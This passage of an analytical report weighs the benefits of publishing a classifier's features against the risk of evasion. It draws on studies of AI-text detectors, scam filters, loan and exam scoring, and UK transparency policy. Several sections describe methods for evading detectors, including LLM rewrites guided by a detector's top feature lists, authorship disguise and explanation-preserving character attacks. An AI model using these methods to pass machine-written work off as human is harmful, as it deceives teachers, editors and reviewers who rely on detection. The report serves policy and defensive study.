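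The plain version only asked for text that reads as human. Another added three examples of human writing, and another added six general rules against habits that people associate with AI. The last two used the detector's features. They gave the model the ten features that contributed most in each direction, with their descriptions and the sizes of their contributions, the passages where each feature was active, and how far the score was above the threshold. In one of these versions the model rewrote the text once. In the other it rewrote the text up to three times, with a fresh list each time, and stopped as soon as the detector no longer flagged it.

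The table gives the attack success rate. The reviews appear twice because the researchers trained separate detectors for reviews by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.1.

| Detector | Plain | Human examples | General rules | Feature list, once | Feature list, up to three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General text** | | | | | |
| Converted | 8.7% | 14.7% | 20.7% | 34.2% | 63.2% |
| Ready-made autoencoder | 5.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 28.1% | 55.1% |
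| Retrained autoencoder | 6.3% | 8.8% | 11.1% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
| **GPT-4o reviews** | | | | | |
| Converted | 0.0% | 1.6% | 29.3% | 38.1% | 83.0% |
| Ready-made autoencoder | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 69.1% |
| Retrained autoencoder | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 19.7% |
| **Llama reviews** | | | | | |
| Converted | 0.6% | 8.7% | 30.9% | 62.5% | 97.1% |
| Ready-made autoencoder | 0.6% | 6.2% | 15.2% | 23.0% | 59.7% |
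| Retrained autoencoder | 0.1% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 3.4% | 21.8% |

Dugan and colleagues summarise the last column as 60–100%, but the full results run from 19.7% to 97.1%.

With the list, the attack also changed fewer words. Against the converted detector for Llama reviews, rewording by the general rules succeeded 30.9% of the time and changed 37% of the words, while one pass with the list succeeded 62.5% of the time and changed 8%. The researchers measured how many words changed but not whether the meaning survived. For GPT-4o reviews, the converted detector's most influential feature is the presence of questions to authors, mentioned in the first section, and a faithful rewrite would keep those questions.

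The general rules are a rough stand-in for the false list that the second section proposed as a control, since they name plausible features without using the detector. They did much better than plain rewriting. An attacker with only common knowledge about AI writing therefore gets some of the benefit of a list, but with heavier editing.

The retrained autoencoder's detector for reviews is the exception, because one pass with its own feature list worked less well than the general rules. Dugan and colleagues explain that the detector's evidence is spread over about 150 features, so a list of ten leaves most of it in place. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the equivalent detector for general text used about 100 features per document and the attack still evaded it more than half the time. That detector was less accurate before the attack, so more of its correct decisions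 were probably near the decision threshold.

The influence of the top features also seems to matter. In the converted detector for Llama reviews, the five most influential features pushing towards AI change the score by 0.59 to 0.99 on average when they occur. In the retrained autoencoder's detector, the range is 0.36 to 0.58. As with the phishing detectors that depended on three easy-to-change features, an attacker can get most of the needed change in the converted detector's score from a few edits.

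The rates aren't a fair ranking of the detectors, because each had its own threshold and so its own false positive rate. The attack also stopped as soon as a text crossed the threshold. The converted detector's AUC on general text therefore fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, and a somewhat lower threshold would have caught some of the rewrites.

### The missing comparison with the neural detector

Dugan and colleagues report results for the rewrites against the three named-feature detectors, but not against the original neural detector. If the rewrites also evaded the neural detector, that would suggest both kinds of detector rely on the named features. Keeping the neural detector would then give an operator no added protection as long as attackers could get a feature list, which anyone can do for a public network by training an autoencoder on it. If the neural detector still caught the rewrites,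 the attack would have exploited something specific to the conversion, such as the small number of features with nonzero weight. The operator could then use the neural detector as a second check.

Even that test would compare the detectors only on rewrites designed for one of them. A comparison also needs an attack designed for the neural detector, in which the same model has the same number of attempts and the same limit on changed words, but gets only the detector's score after each attempt. Running this score-guided attack on the converted detector as well would then separate the effect of the feature list from the effect of the conversion.

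| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The list evades the converted detector more often than scores alone do | The explanation helps even an attacker who has scores, so withholding it gives some protection |
| Scores alone evade the converted detector as often as the list does, and more often than they evade the neural detector | Conversion makes evasion easier, but withholding the list wouldn't help if attackers have scores |
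| Scores alone evade both detectors about as often as the list evades the converted one | Neither names nor conversion matters much once an attacker has scores |
| Scores alone evade the neural detector more often than the converted one | Conversion makes evasion by score-guided rewriting harder |

The third result is plausible because the steered paraphrases of Cheng and colleagues evaded detectors almost completely without using named features. But their method could reword the whole text, whereas the model here had to keep most of it. A list of named features may help more when an attacker can make only a few edits.

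To measure the effect of the names alone, researchers would also have to separate them from the other information supplied with them. An attacker who sees the highlighted passages and their effect on the score might do nearly as well without descriptions, since a word like "thorough" is easy to replace once it is highlighted. Finally, researchers would need to compare three guided attempts with three unguided ones. The experiment allowed only one unguided attempt of each type, so the last column of the results combines the benefit of the list with the benefit of extra attempts.

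### Describing the author instead of the classifier

A list of named features can also describe the text's author rather than the classifier. In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), a small language model read five texts by one person and wrote a profile of the person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote the person's other texts to suppress those habits. It had no access to the classifiers that tried to identify the author. These were fine-tuned networks, so they had no named features.

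The texts were blog posts by ten people and Google reviews by nine. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for identifying the author, so a lower score means the author was better disguised.

| Instructions to the model | Blog posts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Rewrite in a neutral style | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Suppress the habits in the profile | 0.26 | 0.21 |

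Asking for a neutral style worked about as well as supplying the profile. On the reviews, a profile that covered only sentence length did slightly better (0.19) than the full one. Most of the benefit over plain paraphrase seems to have come from simply telling the model to change the style. This fits the result for people who disguised their writing without guidance, who thought of sentence length without a list.

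Khan and colleagues argue that the profile preserves more of the content. Their measurements support this for blog posts but not for reviews, where the neutral rewrites stayed closer to the originals. Using the profile also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one example, "an interesting article on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns".

The disguise also worked less well against a classifier retrained on rewritten reviews, which reached an F1 score of 0.35. An author's profile can therefore help a writer evade an embedding classifier, but a defender who knows the method can recover some of the lost performance by retraining.

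Shokri and colleagues, whose paraphrases appear in the previous section, also told the language model which feature to change for each author. These personalized instructions hid authors better than standard ones and partly reduced the differences between authors. They may help most when an author's style is distinctive in a way that a general request for neutral prose would miss.

### Questions whose answers survive rewording

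Dugan and colleagues' features are easy to edit because many of them refer to single words or punctuation marks. An attacker has fewer easy edits to make when a classifier's features describe the content, even if the list is public.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) describes such a classifier for fiction. The researchers collected 10,272 human short stories and had five language models write stories on the same premises. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how explicitly it states its themes, how often it jumps in time, and whether the main character's choices or outside events resolve the plot. A classifier made of many decision trees used the answers to decide whether a person or a machine wrote each story.

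The classifier reached an average F1 score of 93.2% without any questions about style. It reached 93.9% on stories edited for style, so the editing did not measurably lower its score. By contrast, Russell and colleagues cite an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which training a model to imitate human style cut detection of AI-written creative work from 97% to 3%.

This protection reduces accuracy on unedited stories because it involves ignoring style. Naming the features made almost no difference here, since a classifier with 144 named style measures reached 99.8% and a fine-tuned network reached 99.9%.

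Someone who learns the detector's questions can change the answers only by changing the story. Moving a scene into a flashback takes far more work than replacing the word "thorough", and rewriting the plot so that the hero no longer causes the ending makes it a different story. The list would be more useful to someone who hasn't generated the story yet, because they could ask for flashbacks and ambiguous choices from the start. This would evade the detector, but it wouldn't be paraphrasing.

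The method also needs long texts. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words, and a short email or review wouldn't contain answers to most of these questions. The method depends, too, on the language model reading the text correctly. On a sample of 240 answers, the model's agreement with people was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wording designed to make the model misread a story could harm the method more than ordinary editing for style.

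Research on images suggests that the kind of attack matters here too. The image classifiers in *Interpretable but Fragile?* were less robust than ordinary networks to attacks on their named concepts, but not consistently more or less robust to random disturbances. Named concepts seem to be a weakness mainly when an attacker can change them directly, which for a story means rewriting the plot.

### When a description is wrong

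A feature list can mislead both attackers and the people it is meant to inform. In the converted detector for general text, a feature described as "the phrase such as" raises the AI score by an average of 0.49 when it occurs. Another, described as "the phrase such as used to introduce examples", lowers the score by 1.23. Both descriptions passed the strict test. The two features presumably respond to different contexts that the descriptions don't distinguish. An attacker who deleted every "such as" might remove both features and make the text look more machine-written, and a student told that "such as" counted against them would learn very little.

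Dugan and colleagues give an example of how a faulty description can pass the test. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the language model will describe the feature as the word "Tom" and perfectly predict when it responds. The test can't reveal the error because it uses the same kind of text.

How much such an error hurts the attacker depends on the edit. To remove the feature, the attacker can delete every "Tom", which works but changes more words than necessary. An attacker who wants to add the feature to make a text look human may insert "Tom" in the wrong place and gain nothing. A description that is too narrow instead leads the attacker to miss occurrences, and since the detector counts only the strongest one, a single missed occurrence can keep the feature at full strength.

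A feature may be unstable even if its description is accurate. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes that would alter which features were active. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the active features of two unrelated texts. In most of their tests, such changes altered the features without notably affecting the underlying network's activity.

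If the same holds for detectors, some edits could evade a named-feature detector while barely affecting the original network. This weakness would come from the conversion itself, whether or not the operator published the names. The evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues didn't test a classifier that decides from the features. They also used texts of 5 to 30 tokens, where one token is a large share of the whole, and their search used the network's gradients and didn't require the new token to keep the meaning.

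### A normal explanation for a wrong decision

Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* that an attacker can also use explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP to fool an opaque classifier while leaving the explanation looking much the same.

The program AdvChar uses only the classifier's verdict and the explanation. It starts with the word that the explanation ranks highest and replaces a character in it. If the verdict doesn't change, it moves on to the next word. It stops if the ranking of the words differs too much from the original ranking.

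For instance, a classifier might label a film review positive because of the word "wonderful". AdvChar would alter a letter in that word until the classifier labelled the review negative. The explanation would still mark the altered word as the most important, so an inspector would see that the label was based on a sensible part of the text and might trust it.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested AdvChar on seven neural classifiers with three explanation methods, using film reviews, news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers. It succeeded in 45% to 81% of cases and usually changed two to four characters. They measured the similarity of the old and new explanations by dividing their overlap by their combined extent, so 1 means identical. On film reviews, AdvChar's explanations scored between 0.57 and 0.77, compared with 0.28 to 0.36 for TextBugger, an older attack that does not use explanations.

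The experiment changed characters, which isn't paraphrase, and a spelling checker might undo many of the edits. But it weakens the idea that an opaque classifier gives attackers no guidance. None of these classifiers had named features, and the program selected which words to alter using the explanations alone. An operator who keeps an embedding classifier for safety but shows users which words counted reveals information similar to a feature list.

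In Dugan and colleagues' detectors, the score is the sum of the listed contributions, so a decision can't change unless at least one contribution does. An inspector could still misread the decision if the features' names were wrong.

AdvChar was less able to hide its changes from an explanation method it hadn't targeted. When it kept LIME's explanation of a film review similar, SHAP's explanations before and after the attack overlapped by only 0.11 to 0.14. An operator who compares two methods might therefore notice that something is wrong, unless the attacker has prepared for both.

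## Whether to publish the features

Whichever kind of classifier an operator uses, it can choose how much to disclose, and the choice affects innocent people as well as attackers.

### Degrees of disclosure

An operator can disclose the existence of a classifier, the names of its features, their weights, or the reasons for a single decision. The scam classifier from the first section shows who gains what from each disclosure. One version, which ignores sentence length, wrongly flags an electricity company's reminder about an unpaid bill.

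| What the operator discloses | What a scammer gains | What the electricity company gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a classifier screens messages | Little, since most scammers assume so | It learns why customers may not have seen the reminder, and can ask for a person to read it |
| The feature names | A short list of things to edit | It can object to a feature that seems irrelevant |
| The weights | Enough to calculate the cheapest way past the classifier | It can check a reminder before sending it |
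| The reasons for one decision | Which parts of that message to change | It can reply that a warning about disconnection isn't a threat |

Giving reasons for a score can also reveal the weights. Suppose the operator of the original scam classifier tells the sender that sentence length took 0.8 off the score, the request for money added 1.5 and the threat added 2.0. The sender knows that the sentences average 8 words, so the weight on sentence length is −0.8/8 = −0.1. The other two features are yes/no, so their weights are 1.5 and 2.0. If the operator also gives the total score of 0.7, the sender can work out the constant and has the whole classifier. An operator could avoid this by naming the features that counted without giving the numbers.

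Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that operators can usually disclose a lot without helping people cheat, so the useful question is what to disclose. They later suggest (2026) disclosing information in stages, partially, through an intermediary, or differently to different audiences. For example, an outside auditor could see the weights while senders are told only the reasons for a decision.

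### Moving first or moving blind

If an operator publishes its choice of classifier, writers can respond to it. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. If neither side sees the other's choice, they are in effect moving at the same time. The usual prediction is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. These strategies can be random. For instance, an operator might switch unpredictably between two detectors so that writers have to guess which one to evade.

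*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compares the two games for image classifiers. The attacker uses a substitute model to work out tiny changes to an image, then submits the changed image to the real model. The operator chooses between an ordinary model and one defended against such changes, and the attacker chooses between the same two kinds for the substitute. The only thing the operator might disclose is whether its model is defended.

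The researchers ran nine attacks on two standard image collections, using 181 models in all. On average, attacks did more damage when the attacker practised on the same kind of model the operator used. The table shows the share of images from the larger collection, ImageNet, that the operator's model got wrong under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker practised on | Operator used an undefended model | Operator used a defended model |
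|---|---|---|
| An undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An operator that has to announce its choice should use a defended model. The attacker then practises on a defended model too, and the error rate is 36.41%. An operator that can keep its choice secret does slightly better by randomly using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07% whichever kind of model the attacker practises on, 0.34 percentage points lower than when the choice is announced.

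Disclosure lowered accuracy under attack in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by at most 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could pick the best of the nine attacks, disclosure lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the other collection, CIFAR-10.

Disclosure can never help the operator in this game, because the rules make an operator that discloses commit to one kind of model, and the attacker benefits from knowing which model is in use. If the operator could instead announce that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time and keep each draw secret, the announcement would not help the attacker, who gets 36.07% either way.

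The calculated benefit of secrecy is small partly because the calculation assumes an attacker who knows the whole table and reasons perfectly. Such an attacker already expects a defended model most of the time. A wrong guess lowers an attacker's success much more. On CIFAR-10, the same attack made defended models misclassify 29.47% of images when the attacker had practised on a defended model, but only 15.68% after practice on undefended ones. Fenaux and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of these attacks had used only undefended practice models, so even specialists had been guessing wrong. Secrecy may therefore protect an operator against real attackers by more than 1.04 points, at least until those attackers learn to practise on defended models.

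The reasoning behind the two games also applies to text, but the numbers probably don't. Knowing whether a model is defended gives an attacker far less information than a list of features, which shows a writer what to edit. The image attacks also make changes too small for people to see, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve a message. Someone rewording a scam has to find edits that keep the request intact, which a feature list may help with. The image attacker could also practise on public models of the same kind, which a scammer facing a bank's private filter may not have.

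The game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that every loss for the operator is a gain for the attacker. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) notes that in a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first. The zero-sum assumption fits scam filters fairly well but fits school admissions badly, because the school and a good applicant both gain when the applicant gets in. In some standard examples of this kind, both sides prefer the applicants to move first and the operator to respond. An operator can arrange either order by choosing how often to update its classifier.

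### Publishing a rule that allows for gaming

Strategic classification is the study of how to classify people who change their features to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and may change their features at a cost. The Contestant makes a change only if being accepted is worth more than that cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

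In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this to select pupils, parents can buy books that no one reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the children who will do well are exactly those whose families own at least 100 books, and that any family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school announces a threshold of 100, families with 60 to 99 books will buy enough to qualify. If it announces 140, only families that already had at least 100 can reach it, so the school admits exactly the right children even though everyone knows the rule.

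The accuracy costs some honest families money. Those with 100 to 139 books deserve a place but have to buy books that nobody will read.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this approach works for a broad class of costs, called *separable*. Roughly, each possible set of features has a score, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their scores. The Jury can then rank people by score and only has to find the right threshold, which it can do from a moderate number of examples. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. No efficient method can always find such a rule, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

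Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They used 15 named features and rated how much changing each one would hurt a spammer. They rated removing a web address or phone number as ten times as harmful as adding words or capital letters, because the spam needs that contact information to make money. Their classifier weights features according to these ratings, so it relies mainly on what spammers can't easily change.

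The researchers compared their classifier with a standard linear one that ignored gaming. Theirs was more accurate even when the simulated spammers changed their features only a little, and even when changing features was harder or easier for the spammers than the researchers had assumed. A mixture of the two classifiers often did better still. The spammers altered feature values rather than actual reviews, and the researchers used their own judgement to set how hard each feature was to change, so the test shows only that a rough estimate of this difficulty can be good enough.

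### When hiding the rule harms the operator

An operator might build a classifier that accounts for gaming and then keep it secret as an extra precaution. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can backfire. People who don't know the rule will still try to infer it, for instance from what happened to their friends, and act on their guesses.

A small mistake about a secret threshold can affect many people, because those who respond to a rule tend to do just enough to meet it. Suppose the school keeps its threshold of 140 books secret and families come to believe it is 138. The two thresholds differ only for families with 138 or 139 books. But every family with 98 to 137 books buys just enough to reach 138, and the school refuses them all. No family that started with 100 to 139 books gets a place, though all of them deserved one.

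If families believe the threshold is 150, those with 100 to 109 books think they can't get a place and don't try. Families with 110 to 139 books get in, but buy more books than they needed to.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the operator's error rate when people respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. The price can be negative, because people who would have successfully gamed the published rule sometimes guess wrong and fail.

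Secrecy provably harms the operator whenever the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. The price of opacity is then positive. Suppose the published rule would get 5% of people wrong, and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. Secrecy can correct at most the 5%, so at least 7% must go from right to wrong, and the total number of errors rises.

The researchers then simulated applicants for 20,222 loans from the American lending site Prosper, using the site's risk scores as the correct answers. Each applicant could change six features, such as the number of credit inquiries, after seeing how the classifier had treated a sample of other people. Secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small and by about 4 when they included 4,096 people.

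Applicants with few contacts fared worst. When samples were small, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants, all of whom it would have approved under a published rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had changed nothing, but lenders had refused all but one of her contacts. This misled her into changing her features, and the lender refused her too.

These results compare a secret rule with a published one when both are designed to allow for gaming, so they don't show that an ordinary secret rule, designed without gaming in mind, does worse than a published one. An operator that can predict what people will believe about a secret rule can also take those beliefs into account when designing it. The argument for publishing also applies only when deserving people try to influence the outcome. Few innocent senders adjust their emails to suit a scam filter,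 but students who write their own essays may well edit them for fear of an AI detector. A student who guesses wrong about the features could make an honest essay look more machine-written.

### A field test of disclosure

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested disclosure on people rather than simulated attackers. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose usage resembled that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner.

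The app scored people by a linear rule with three named features. For income, it added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text and added 0.065 cents for each incoming text. The researchers revealed the rule to people chosen at random and gave them a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

People who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule shifted toward what it rewarded. Both averages were too noisy to be sure of, but the scores became less accurate when people knew the rule.

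The researchers had built a second kind of rule that accounted for gaming. They first paid people to change one behaviour at a time to measure how easily each could change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, so the new rule for income cut the penalty for each outgoing text to 0.107 cents. The table shows the typical error in dollars, combining the rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

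| Rule | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Built to allow for gaming | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate the loss from openness at about 8%, comparing the hidden ordinary rule with the published new one. That is the right comparison for an operator that would otherwise use an ordinary secret rule. But the new rule was also more accurate than the ordinary one when both were hidden, and publishing it raised its error by 13%.

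This is close to the experiment proposed in the second section, in which some people know the features, others don't, and both face the same classifier. The result supports the view that a list of features helps people change their scores. It doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the weights, because participants received both, and no group received a false list. Participants were also changing their habits rather than rewording a text. The income rule explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the percentages may not apply to a classifier that works well.

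### Gaming and improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* that some of the changes people make in response to a rule are ones the operator wants, although every such change has counted as a problem so far. A student who learns that an exam tests algebra can study algebra or learn tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Both raise the mark, but only studying improves the student's algebra.

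Their model shows when a published rule can encourage the right kind of effort. Suppose an essay scorer measures vocabulary and organisation, and a student can spend time in three ways. The points gained per hour are invented.

| One hour spent on | Vocabulary | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising long words | 3 | 0 |
| Memorising a template essay | 0 | 3 |
| Practising writing | 2 | 2 |

If the scorer counts only vocabulary, an hour of memorising words raises the grade by 3 points and an hour of practice raises it by 2. If both features count equally, memorising raises the grade by only 1.5 points, while practice still raises it by 2. Practice is the best choice when vocabulary has between a third and two-thirds of the weight, although it is never the quickest way to raise either feature alone.

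Now suppose that an hour of practice gains only 1 point on each feature. The student could get the same result from 20 minutes of memorising words and 20 minutes of memorising a template, so no choice of weights will make practice worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if a weighted sum can't reward the intended effort, neither can any more complicated formula in which a higher feature value never lowers the grade. The operator then needs better features, such as one that practice improves and memorising doesn't.

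Hiding the weights would remove much of this incentive, because students can't respond to weights they don't know. Real students also differ from those in the model, who always want a higher grade and know how the scorer works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only want to pass and may not fully understand the classifier.

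Publishing may even help an operator whose features are easy to fake. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses an employer that judges applicants on one feature that makes them better at the job and another that is only correlated with talent. If the employer hides the second feature, talented applicants stand out without much effort. If the employer publishes it, everyone copies it and it becomes useless, so talented applicants have to improve the first feature instead. Under some conditions the employer then gets better workers, but the applicants are often worse off because of the extra effort.

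How much publishing the features can encourage improvement depends on what the classifier is for. If someone learns that a comment filter penalises insults and rewrites an insult as a criticism, they have done what the operator wanted. Rewording a text changes the evidence used to detect AI authorship but not who wrote the text, so publishing those features can't encourage improvement in the same way.

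Cofone and Strandburg's definition of gaming excludes another harmless kind of response, because it covers only changes that win people a result they don't deserve. The electricity company isn't gaming the scam filter if it rewords its reminder so that customers receive it. They argue that disclosure causes harmful gaming only if the features are loosely tied to what the operator cares about, people can change them in practice, and the changes lead to wrong decisions.

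### How far secrecy can be relied on

Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy is "not a robust solution" to gaming, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Attackers recovered most of the feature names in Chrome's phishing filter from the program itself. The second section describes how others learn to evade a classifier by querying it. People can also pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected credit records from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

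Secret rules also tend to favour insiders who know how the system works, as Kleinberg and Raghavan observe. The loan simulation shows how this can happen without a leak, since well-connected applicants see more decisions. A student whose school pays for coaching on an essay scorer has a similar advantage. Publishing the rule gives everyone the same information, though it doesn't make them equally able to use it. In the Kenyan experiment, people near the top of the range found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom.

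Cofone and Strandburg argue that an operator can cite gaming as a reason for secrecy to avoid scrutiny of a classifier that is biased or works poorly. They would make operators justify secrecy when a classifier makes far more errors of one type than another, or treats social groups very differently. They accept that gaming does real harm, including worse decisions and wasted effort.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that imperfect secrecy can still be useful. If the feature list is secret, an attacker has to use queries, time or money to discover the features. This may be enough to deter someone who wants to send one message, even if it only delays a professional spammer. The delay helps if the operator can use it to retrain the classifier. An operator who keeps the features secret can also decide to publish them later, which is a reason to wait because publication can't be undone.

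Some defenders also question whether openness is worth the harm. Cofone and Strandburg quote Sandvig and colleagues, who suggest that helping spammers and hackers could do more damage than undetected discrimination on a platform. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of a compromise at Reddit, which, when they wrote in 2014, published most of its code but kept secret a small part that protected voting from automated accounts.

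Using secrecy to delay evasion works only if the operator notices quickly when evasion begins. Björkegren and colleagues object that it can take years to discover that someone has gamed a system, and that repeated retraining may never reach a stable model. In their simulations, it sometimes converged slowly or not at all. Users complain about missed spam within hours, so secrecy and frequent updates may suit spam filters well. A university may never find out which essays got past its detector, so it couldn't tell when secrecy had stopped working.

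Before publishing a rule, an operator can estimate how much doing so would increase its error. Björkegren and colleagues calculated this from how easily people could change each behaviour, which they could measure without revealing which features the rule used. They predicted that publishing the rule would raise the error by at most 4%, about half of the 8% they later measured.

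## How high-stakes uses weigh openness against evasion

Even if an operator can estimate how many more errors openness will cause, it still has to decide whether openness is worth those errors. That depends on who each kind of error harms and whether anyone can correct it afterwards.

| Use | Who suffers from a missed case | Who suffers from a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scoring | Candidates competing with someone whose grade is too high, and colleges that rely on the grades | A candidate who wrote an honest but unusual essay |
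| Detecting AI-written coursework | Students who did their own work, and employers who trust the degree | A student who may lose a grade or a place |
| Detecting AI-written peer reviews | Scientists whose papers nobody read properly | A reviewer accused of not doing the work |
| Fraud screening | The people or public funds that lose the money | An honest applicant whose payment comes late or not at all |

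### Exam scoring

ETS could publish how e-rater's features work partly because a human reader grades any high-stakes essay that triggers one of its checks. This review hardly penalizes a candidate who wrote an honest essay, and it gives nonsense the low grade it deserves. The reader can decide the grade because everything relevant to it is on the page.

### Detecting machine-written work

Human review helps less when the question is who wrote a text. A teacher who rereads a flagged essay can judge its quality but usually can't tell whether a student or a language model wrote it. Earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay may settle the question, but the teacher can turn to those whether or not the detector uses named features.

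Named features can show the teacher how much weight a flag deserves. Dugan and colleagues write that people who use these detectors now often treat them as black boxes that they can't inspect or contest. An accused reviewer could learn from their peer-review detectors that one of the strongest signs of a human reviewer is a sentence that starts with "I", which occurs in 78,205 human reviews and 10,209 AI ones. Another is "seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion, which occurs in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI ones. A reviewer who writes impersonally and states opinions flatly would show neither sign. An editor who knew this, and not just that the detector was 82% confident, might reasonably conclude that the flag reflected the reviewer's style.

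Wrongful flags may also fall mostly on certain kinds of writers. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a detector wrongly flagged 76% of academic texts, which were abstracts of scientific papers. Its embeddings grouped these abstracts with machine-written texts but kept casual Reddit posts separate. A university that tested this detector only on casual writing could badly underestimate how often it would wrongly flag academics' work.

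### Fraud screening

Operators that screen for fraud have a stronger reason for secrecy, because some of the people they screen are professional criminals who will try again. The British government still makes openness the default. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires central government bodies to publish, or show how they plan to publish, a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly.

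The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) lets departments leave out details that would help people game a tool. To decide what to withhold, a department imagines that someone has requested the full record under freedom of information law. It can leave out whatever it could lawfully refuse to release. The policy includes sample wording for a department that won't describe its datasets because the details could show "malicious actors" how to evade the tool and so endanger national defence.

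Under the policy, departments should usually give less detail rather than none, for instance by naming the type of data instead of each source. The policy accepts commercial secrecy less readily, on the grounds that companies that want to sell tools to public bodies should be comfortable with the openness people expect of the public sector.

The accompanying guidance, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives the example of a fraudster who changes their behaviour to avoid triggering a warning. It suggests that a department can often still explain how the tool fits into the overall decision. An honest applicant can then find out whether a person makes the final decision and how to reach them, while the explanation gives a fraudster very little help in avoiding detection.

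The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what staff do with it. The policy covers tools that help customs officers decide what to search and tools that help decide who is eligible for benefits. A needless search delays a traveller, but a family wrongly refused benefits could lose its income. The case for telling people the reasons is therefore much stronger for benefits tools, even if both kinds use similar features.

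The guidance also warns that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence" and that a tool relying on it probably has flaws that need fixing anyway. Some evasions of text classifiers exploit such flaws. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets got 41% of AI texts past the detector. Converting the lookalikes back before classification cut this to 2%, and this fix works just as well when it is public. Rewording has no such fix, since paraphrasing every text before scoring it also removes evidence of authorship, as Shill and Nandi found.

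### Ten thousand essays

An example with invented numbers shows what a university would have to weigh. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written, and can choose between two systems. Each wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written essays, or 1%. One system gives accused students only a score, and 20% of the innocent ones appeal successfully. The other names the features that counted, which raises successful appeals to 60%, but this also helps cheats, raising evasion from 10% to 30%.

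| | Score only | Named reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent students flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Cleared on appeal | 19 | 57 |
| Wrongful flags that stand | 76 | 38 |
| Machine-written essays missed | 50 | 150 |

Naming the reasons means that 38 fewer wrongful flags stand and 100 more machine-written essays get through. It is therefore worthwhile if a standing wrongful flag is more than 100/38, or about 2.6, times as bad as a missed case. In general,

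break-even ratio = (machine-written essays × rise in evasion) / (wrongful flags × rise in successful appeals)

If evasion doesn't rise, the ratio is zero, and naming the reasons is worthwhile however little the university cares about wrongful flags. Other changes to the assumptions also greatly affect the result.

| Assumption changed | Fewer wrongful flags stand | More cases missed | Break-even ratio |
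|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 100 | 2.6 |
| Evasion stays at 10% | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Evasion rises only to 15% | 38 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Named reasons raise successful appeals only to 30% | 9.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 2,000 essays are machine-written | 32 | 400 | 12.5 |
| 5% of honest essays are flagged | 190 | 100 | 0.5 |

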